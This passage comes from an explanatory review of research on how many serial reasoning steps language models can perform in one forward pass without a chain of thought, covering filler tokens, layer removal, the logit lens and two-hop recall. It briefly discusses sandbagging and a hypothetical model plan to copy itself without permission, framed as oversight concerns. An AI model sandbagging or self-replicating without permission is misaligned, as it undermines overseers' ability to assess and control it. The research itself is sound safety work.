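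Counting from 1 to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on nested operations from 45.8% to 57.0%, but had no effect on Qwen3-235B's score. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 61.7% to 91.7%. That result is less reliable, because its developer doesn't let outsiders insert text at the start of the model's answer, and the model may have produced usable filler more often on some questions than on others. Using 500 counting tokens raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points. On a numerical test of strategic scheming, ten counting tokens lowered its score by 14 points.

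Repeating the question can also help, according to earlier work by Greenblatt that Baherwani and colleagues cite but didn't extend. A plausible reason is that each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the model processes the start of the question without access to the rest. If the question is repeated, every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. Like filler, the second copy adds no serial depth.

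### Two problems at one token position

A model with spare depth might also be able to work on two problems at once. In an early test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to apply a scrambling function from the prompt several times to a number, as in f(f(f(3))), and give only the result. After 900 training examples, it could apply the function up to six times, though its accuracy fell as the number of applications grew. The researchers then asked it to compute results from two different functions and give only their sum. The model could do this when each function was applied once, but it could not learn to do it when each was applied twice, even after several attempts with easier training material.

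Arithmetic gave a similar result. GPT-3.5 learned to do five alternating additions and multiplications in a row. When it had to work through two separate chains and add their results, it managed three operations in one chain and one in the other, and perhaps three and two. That is about as many steps in total as it managed in a single chain, or fewer.

This pattern probably comes from a limit on how much one position could hold or from what the model learned in training. Depth alone wouldn't produce it, since two chains of two steps can run in parallel and are no deeper than one such chain, apart from the final addition. Five alternating operations may also take fewer than five sequential steps. Adding 3 and then doubling gives the same result as doubling and then adding 6, so a model could combine the operations in pairs.

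GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and OpenAI hasn't explained how its fine-tuning service worked. Critics suspected that the service adjusted only a small part of the model. If so, full training might have succeeded. The newer models that Brauer and colleagues tested can retrieve two independent facts and add them, but without filler they get only about a quarter of the sums right.

### Why horizons have grown faster than depth

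If the no-CoT horizon doubles every year, it grows eightfold in three years. Sheffield and colleagues project that the depth of standard transformers will grow 22% a year, or 1.8-fold over three years. Depth alone could explain the horizon's growth only if the horizon rose with roughly the 3.5th power of depth. The gap between the two growth rates may be larger, because the depth of open models hardly changed in the three years after GPT-4.

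The two rates conflict less than they seem to, because the number of layers a task needs doesn't always rise in proportion to its length. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments, about five more layers were enough to handle twice as many permutations. A 60-layer model that becomes 22% deeper gains 13 layers, enough at that rate for more than two doublings. If most questions in *Think Fast* had such shortcuts, slow growth in depth could easily account for a yearly doubling. On tasks with no shortcut, 22% more depth allows at most 22% more steps, so something else must explain the rest of the doubling.

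Part of the improvement probably comes from models becoming more reliable at each step. If a chain has six operations and each succeeds independently, a model that gets each one right 78% of the time solves 23% of the chains, while one that gets each right 92% of the time solves 61%, even though both do the same number of steps. Larger models may also do more in one step, for instance by recalling the product of two numbers that a smaller model has to calculate.

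Memorisation could account for some of the growth on public benchmarks. A competition problem may take a person half an hour, but a model that memorised the solution in training can answer it without reasoning. But models have improved just as clearly on problems they can't have memorised. GPT-5.2 solved 23% of the nested-operation problems that Baherwani and colleagues generated themselves, and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of them. Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the newly written multi-hop questions. Broader knowledge may still help with the multi-hop questions, since a model has to recall each fact quickly and early enough to use it.

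The explanation with the most direct support is that models use their existing depth better. Models with dozens of layers have failed at tasks that need only two look-ups, and DeepSeek V3 has represented both numbers in a sum without adding them. Better training could correct such failures without adding layers, and could keep doing so for years before the architecture became the limit. Nobody knows how close current models are to that limit.

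Undisclosed changes in architecture may matter especially for Astra, if it loops its layers. Looping would let a model find a bridge entity late in one pass through its layers and look up facts about it early in the next, so it could help with multi-hop questions more than the added depth suggests. Astra's estimated horizon is 5 to 13 times that of GPT-5.5, while Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that Astra's depth is two or three times that of OpenAI's previous models. These estimates are too rough to show whether looping caused the jump in horizon. Hidden changes are harder to test as an explanation for the longer trend, because the companies with the best models don't publish their models' depth.

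### Ability, effort and elicitation

A wrong answer may mean that the model can't do the task in one pass, or that it didn't try. Sheffield and colleagues raise this problem about *Think Fast*. Modern models have learned to reason in text before answering, and may give the first plausible answer when they aren't allowed to. A model could also fail on purpose to appear less capable, which researchers call sandbagging.

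The opposite error is also possible, because some models have difficulty answering without reasoning, and outsiders have to trust the company's interface to report whether a model produced hidden reasoning. The interface reported none for Astra. Astra's failures on short multi-hop questions also suggest that it wasn't using hidden reasoning, because those questions should be easy with a chain of thought.

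Fine-tuning can bring out much more of a model's ability than prompting does. With 50 solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 got about 60% of the answers right when it had to apply a function twice, and it did poorly when it had to apply one three times. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples raised the limit to about six applications, so testing with prompts alone would have missed half of what the model could do.

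But Sheffield and colleagues point out that heavy training on questions like those in the test may teach the model new abilities instead of revealing old ones. GPT-3.5 may have learned to do the six applications during fine-tuning. Researchers who want to know what a deployed model can do today should therefore avoid teaching it anything. The fine-tuned result is more useful for estimating what the same architecture could do after the next round of training, though even that estimate may be too low.

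Training doesn't reliably bring out hidden abilities either. Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to use filler tokens better, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made the model better at the tasks and gave it strong preferences for certain kinds of filler, such as colours and fruits for multiplication, but it didn't produce a lasting advantage from filler in later tests. The model became more likely to get at least one of eight attempts right but hardly more likely to succeed on any single attempt. This could mean that the architecture can't do much more with filler, or that they didn't find the right training method.

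### Measuring the architecture or the behaviour

Sheffield and colleagues prefer to define opaque serial depth by counting steps in the architecture, because there is no standard way to elicit a model's best performance without a chain of thought. For a very different kind of model, it might not even be clear what fine-tuning means or which methods would be fair. Two teams could therefore test the same model honestly and get very different horizons. If they agreed on how to count gates, they should get similar depths, and they could do this before anyone trains the model.

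The count is also harder to influence than a measured horizon. A company can lower the horizon by testing carelessly, and a model can lower it by sandbagging without the company's knowledge, but neither changes the length of the longest path through the network.

Sheffield and colleagues still think behavioural tests are well worth running, because they come closer to what matters for oversight. They expect harmful plans, such as a model's plan to run copies of itself without permission, to need many dependent steps, since the model would have to develop and revise a strategy. The depth count gives an upper limit on those steps but doesn't show when a model starts using its layers better. Pachocki's ratio to GPT-4 would have given little warning of Astra's jump on questions like those in ARC-AGI-2.

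Successes in these tests are also more conclusive than failures. If a model reliably solves new problems in one forward pass, it has enough depth for them, even if theory predicted otherwise. If it fails, a better prompt or a few hundred training examples might change the result. A no-CoT horizon is therefore most useful as a lower bound on what the model can do. A company that wants to claim that its model can't plan something without writing it down needs an upper bound, and the only firm one so far comes from the architecture, which allows a serial depth of thousands of gates.

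## Measurements of how many layers a trained model uses

A model's depth bound stays the same even if half of its layers contribute little after training. Researchers measure how many layers a model uses by recording or altering the vectors inside models whose weights are public.

Most methods for measuring how many layers a model uses depend on the way transformer layers update a token's vector. Each layer computes a change and adds it to the vector, so the vector after layer 30 is the original plus 30 changes. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If layer 12 is removed, the other 29 layers still add their changes, although layers 13 to 30 compute theirs from slightly different input.

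### Removing layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed the block of layers across which the vectors changed direction least, then briefly fine-tuned the model to compensate for the removal. Removing up to about half of the 80 layers in Meta's Llama-2-70B had little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Beyond that point, the score dropped abruptly to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The limit was about 35% of the layers for Mistral-7B and 20% for models in the Qwen family. Deep layers, except the last one, were the easiest to remove.

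Removing layers shows what share of them a model can lose before it fails a particular test, and that share depends heavily on the test. Llama-2-70B got worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, as soon as it lost any layers. Its error in predicting ordinary text rose steadily. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers store most of the knowledge and deeper ones do more complicated computation.

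The share of layers that can be removed from a model may differ from the share the model doesn't use. A layer can seem more important than it was because, once it is removed, the next layer receives vectors unlike any it received in training. It can seem less important if fine-tuning after the removal teaches other layers to do its work.

### Changing the order of layers

Removing a layer shows whether the model needs that layer, but not whether the layer needs the output of the one before it. If ten layers worked equally well in parallel, they would add only one layer to the longest chain of dependent steps, even if the model needed all ten.

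In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged the 32 layers of Llama2-7B without fine-tuning. Swapping two adjacent layers did little harm, except among the first and last few. They also ran the middle layers in reverse order, in random order, or in parallel with their outputs averaged. Scores fell gradually in all three cases, but stayed higher than when the same layers were skipped. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one was far worse, so the layers do different work, even though the model still performs fairly well on most tests when their order changes.

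Mathematics was again the exception. Most changes lowered scores on GSM8K more than on other tests, and running layers side by side lowered them especially. Another result suggests that order matters. When Sun and colleagues fed the averaged output of the side-by-side layers back through the same layers several times, the model regained much of its lost performance. The best number of repeats grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers involved. We would expect this if some layers can contribute only once they receive other layers' results, which happens on the next repeat.

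Reordering a model's layers measures how much a test score drops when the layers can no longer build on each other in the usual way. A small drop implies that the model uses a short chain of layers only if the test contains problems that need a long one.

### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

Researchers can use the logit lens to find the layer at which a model's prediction starts to resemble its final one. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B this happens around the middle of the model, and they infer that the second half mostly adjusts probabilities. Using the method this way means assuming that middle layers represent words the same way as the last layer, and that the model has finished its reasoning once its prediction settles.

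Averages over many tokens can hide the tokens that need many layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that early layers mostly predict common words, which later layers replace with words that fit the context. When an answer was several tokens long, the first token needed more layers than the rest. For example, the first token of a long name may require recalling who the person is, while the remaining tokens only complete the name.

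Information in a vector may also have no effect on the answer. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models trained on nested brackets. Each bracket's nesting depth could be read from the vectors, but the models didn't need that information. A readout can therefore show an intermediate result that is not a step in computing the answer.

### Tracing which layers depend on each other

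To measure dependence directly, Csordás and colleagues skip one layer and see how much each later layer's contribution changes. If c is a later layer's normal contribution and c′ is its contribution after the skip, the measure is

‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖,

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. A result of 0 means that the later layer didn't depend on the skipped one at all.

In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed what later layers computed, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less. Yet the late layers mattered about as much for the output as the early ones. They seem to adjust the prediction mostly independently of each other. If the last 40 layers were completely independent, they would add only one layer to the longest chain of dependent layers, making it 41 layers long. The real figure is probably higher because the late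 layers still depended weakly on each other.

These results come from ten GSM8K problems. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change at any token instead of the average, to detect layers that matter only occasionally. But ten grade-school math problems may include none that need all of the model's layers.

They also removed one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, without letting the effect spread. Repeating this for every pair gives a map of the direct links between layers. The longest path through this map would approximate effective serial depth, but its length depends on how strong a link must be to count. The path could also combine links from different tokens or problems, so that no single computation follows all of it.

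Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how much each layer affects later tokens. The score hardly changed between easy and hard mathematics problems, or as questions required more hops of reasoning. They also used linear maps to predict one model's vectors from another's. Layers of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B best matched layers at the same relative position in the 48-layer 14B model. Layer 14, for example, corresponded roughly to layer 24. The larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers.

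The depth score counts only effects on later tokens, though, so it misses a chain that ends at the token where the answer appears. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) also points out that the earlier studies averaged over every token of the generated answer, most of which may need little reasoning.

Csordás and colleagues found that later steps of a calculation did use later layers in 244-million-parameter models trained only on mathematics. The effect was stronger in models that repeat their layers, especially when they weren't trained to predict the questions. Transformers therefore don't have to use a fixed depth, and different training might make large models use more of their layers.

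### Reasoning models and harder problems

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, used these methods to measure Qwen models of several sizes. They compared each model with a version that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of thought. One measure is the layer where contributions stop cancelling parts of the vector and start reinforcing them. Another is the layer where the difference between the early and final predictions falls below half its maximum. The last is the layer where the top five predicted tokens overlap with the final five by more than 30%.

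The table gives the number of layers up to each of these points on GSM8K.

| Model | Total layers | Reinforcement begins | Difference halves | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 17 | 23 | 24 |
| Its reasoning version | 28 | 17 | 2 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 12 | 24 | 25 |
| Its reasoning version | 28 | 17 | 25 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 31 | 41 | 46 |
| Its reasoning version | 48 | 31 | 40 | 45 |
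| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 47 | 58 | 60 |
| Its reasoning version | 64 | 43 | 56 | 59 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models use more layers but about the same share of them, and that reasoning training doesn't increase that share. Depth scores on competition mathematics were also close to those on common-sense questions. But the measures give different results. Qwen2.5-32B uses either 73% or 94% of its layers, depending on the measure. For the smallest reasoning model, one measure gives 2 layers on GSM8K but 21 on HellaSwag. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

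The result for reasoning models is also less surprising than it may seem, because a model that writes out its steps can get by with little work before each token, even on a hard problem. To find out whether reasoning training lets a model take more steps per pass, researchers would have to measure the model while it answers without a chain of thought.

### Two-step recall inside a model

Two-hop questions give researchers a definite intermediate result to look for. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where a model has to identify John Lennon, the bridge entity, before it can recall Yoko Ono. They excluded questions that the model could answer with part of the prompt missing, since those might not require both steps.

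A vector can be read by copying it into another prompt that leads the model to name and describe whatever the vector represents. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly, and the final answer became readable at the end of the prompt around layer 13 or 14. When the model answered incorrectly despite knowing both facts, the bridge entity became readable at layer 12 on average and the final answer at layer 17. Some other models showed no such delay. The correct answer was still readable in 40% of these incorrect cases, so a readable result may have no effect on the output.

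Biran and colleagues also ran the experiment that Brauer and colleagues cite, copying vectors from later layers back into earlier ones. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token, which suggests that these models often find the bridge entity too late. But they counted a question as corrected if copying between any pair of layers fixed the answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some of the corrections may be due to chance.

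Results from LLaMA 3 70B suggest that extra layers help little. In correctly answered questions, the bridge entity became readable only around layer 27 of 80, a third of the way up, compared with just over a quarter in the 32-layer model. The larger model therefore took about three times as many layers to finish the first look-up, which is consistent with it spreading similar work over more layers. If each look-up took a fixed number of layers, the larger model would have finished the first one at about the same layer as the smaller model and had far more room for others.

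These models can therefore carry out about two dependent recalls in a pass, but not reliably. The number depends on where they store facts as well as how many layers they have. The models in *Physics of Language Models* mostly failed at two-hop questions even when both facts were in the prompt, so storage is not the only obstacle. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment on a five-step task that found intermediate results in the layers but no final result, apparently because the model had run out of layers. Newer models such as Astra manage longer chains, but outsiders can't inspect their internals.

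*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined questions with up to four hops that the models answered correctly. In Llama 3 8B, the answer to four-hop questions became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. This reversal did not appear with two-hop questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues propose that the model recalls many related facts at once in its early layers and selects among them later. Some answers may also be guessable without every step, for instance when the question asks for a continent. A correct answer to a four-hop question therefore doesn't prove that the model took four dependent steps.

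### Looped models

Looping could let a model use its early layers a second time, as copying vectors back does, but it is unclear whether trained models use their loops this way. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that the vectors at each point in the loop often settle to fixed values, and that each loop tends to repeat the stages of an ordinary model. Once the vectors stop changing, more loops raise the depth bound but not the effective serial depth.

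Harder problems may delay this. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) traced the influence of training examples through each loop of a model trained with 32 loops on average. Later loops kept more influence on hard problems than on easy ones. This suggests that the model used more depth on harder problems, unlike the ordinary models that Csordás and colleagues tested. But *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes the evidence for a readable chain of intermediate results across loops as mixed. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) notes that the same weights can do different things in different loops because their inputs differ, so loops can't be counted as identical reasoning steps.

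### Why a removable layer may still matter

If only one question in a hundred needs a model's last 20 layers, removing them could lower the average score by just one percentage point. That question may matter most to someone who wants to know whether a model can plan without writing anything down. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found that removing one or two layers can ruin a model's performance on long reasoning problems while its scores on knowledge tests stay stable. Fine-tuning didn't restore this ability.

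However, small errors add up in long written solutions. If removing a layer raised the chance of a fatal mistake from 0.1% to 1% per step, success on a 200-step solution would fall from 82% to 13%. The layer might have made each step slightly more reliable without lengthening any chain of computation within a forward pass.

Other parts of the model can also make up for a missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that after researchers disabled one attention layer, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced part of this to a limited set of neurons in the last layer, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists normalisation as another known cause. For example, if two contributions at right angles have lengths 3 and 4, their sum has length 5. Normalising the sum to length 1 shrinks the larger contribution to 0.8. Without the smaller one, the larger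 contribution would be 1 after normalisation, a quarter more. Because of this compensation, a model that can do without a layer may still use it in normal operation.

Similarity between layers is even weaker evidence of idleness. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, condense it into the number

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)),

where L is the number of layers, ρ(k) is the average similarity between vectors k layers apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. If all the vectors are identical, D is 1. If they have nothing in common, D equals L. Models with at least 7 billion parameters scored between 1.15 and 2.30 despite having 32 to 64 layers, which sounds as if they used hardly any.

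But a 64-layer model in which every layer added something completely new would score only 1.97. Each vector contains all the earlier contributions, so neighbouring vectors are similar. If a vector is the sum of 30 unrelated contributions of equal size, adding another gives a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original, where 1 means the same direction. Most of the models scored 20–44% below the value for completely new contributions, largely because their layers made related changes. Gahtan and colleagues warn against interpreting a low score as unused depth.

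### What a sound measurement would need

Researchers first need tasks in which they know the length of the dependency chain. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* uses short stories about family relations, with a known number of links between two people. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) uses chains of substitutions. Researchers still need to check whether a model could solve such tasks with a parallel shortcut, since family relations can combine in pairs, as permutations do. The questions should also be new, and a model should not be able to guess the answers from part of the prompt.

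Researchers also need to intervene at every step. Suppose a model must work out A, then B from A, then C from B. Researchers could replace its internal value for A with one from another problem and check that B and C change to match. They could then replace B and check that C changes while A stays the same. These replacements keep the model's internal vectors closer to normal than deleting a layer does. If every replacement has the predicted effect, and the steps happen in successive layers, the number of steps is a lower limit on the model's effective serial depth. If C stays correct after B is replaced, the model has another route to the answer.

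To learn whether extra layers add steps, researchers would also need to compare models that differ in depth but not in training data or computing power. The two Qwen models that Csordás and colleagues compared differ almost tenfold in size. *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) comes closer, with 30 models of varied shape. Its 64-layer model with 6.4 billion parameters predicted text worse than a 32-layer one with 6.9 billion, giving the correct next token about 11% less probability on average. But the paper measured average prediction error, and a deeper model could have a higher error and still carry out longer chains of steps.

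In a suitable pair, one model might have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the other 64 layers and vectors of about 2,900, which gives them roughly the same number of parameters. If the deeper model solved longer chains, and interventions revealed more steps in it, the extra layers would have added serial reasoning. If it solved the same chains but used twice as many layers for each step, the extra layers would only have spread the same reasoning over more layers.
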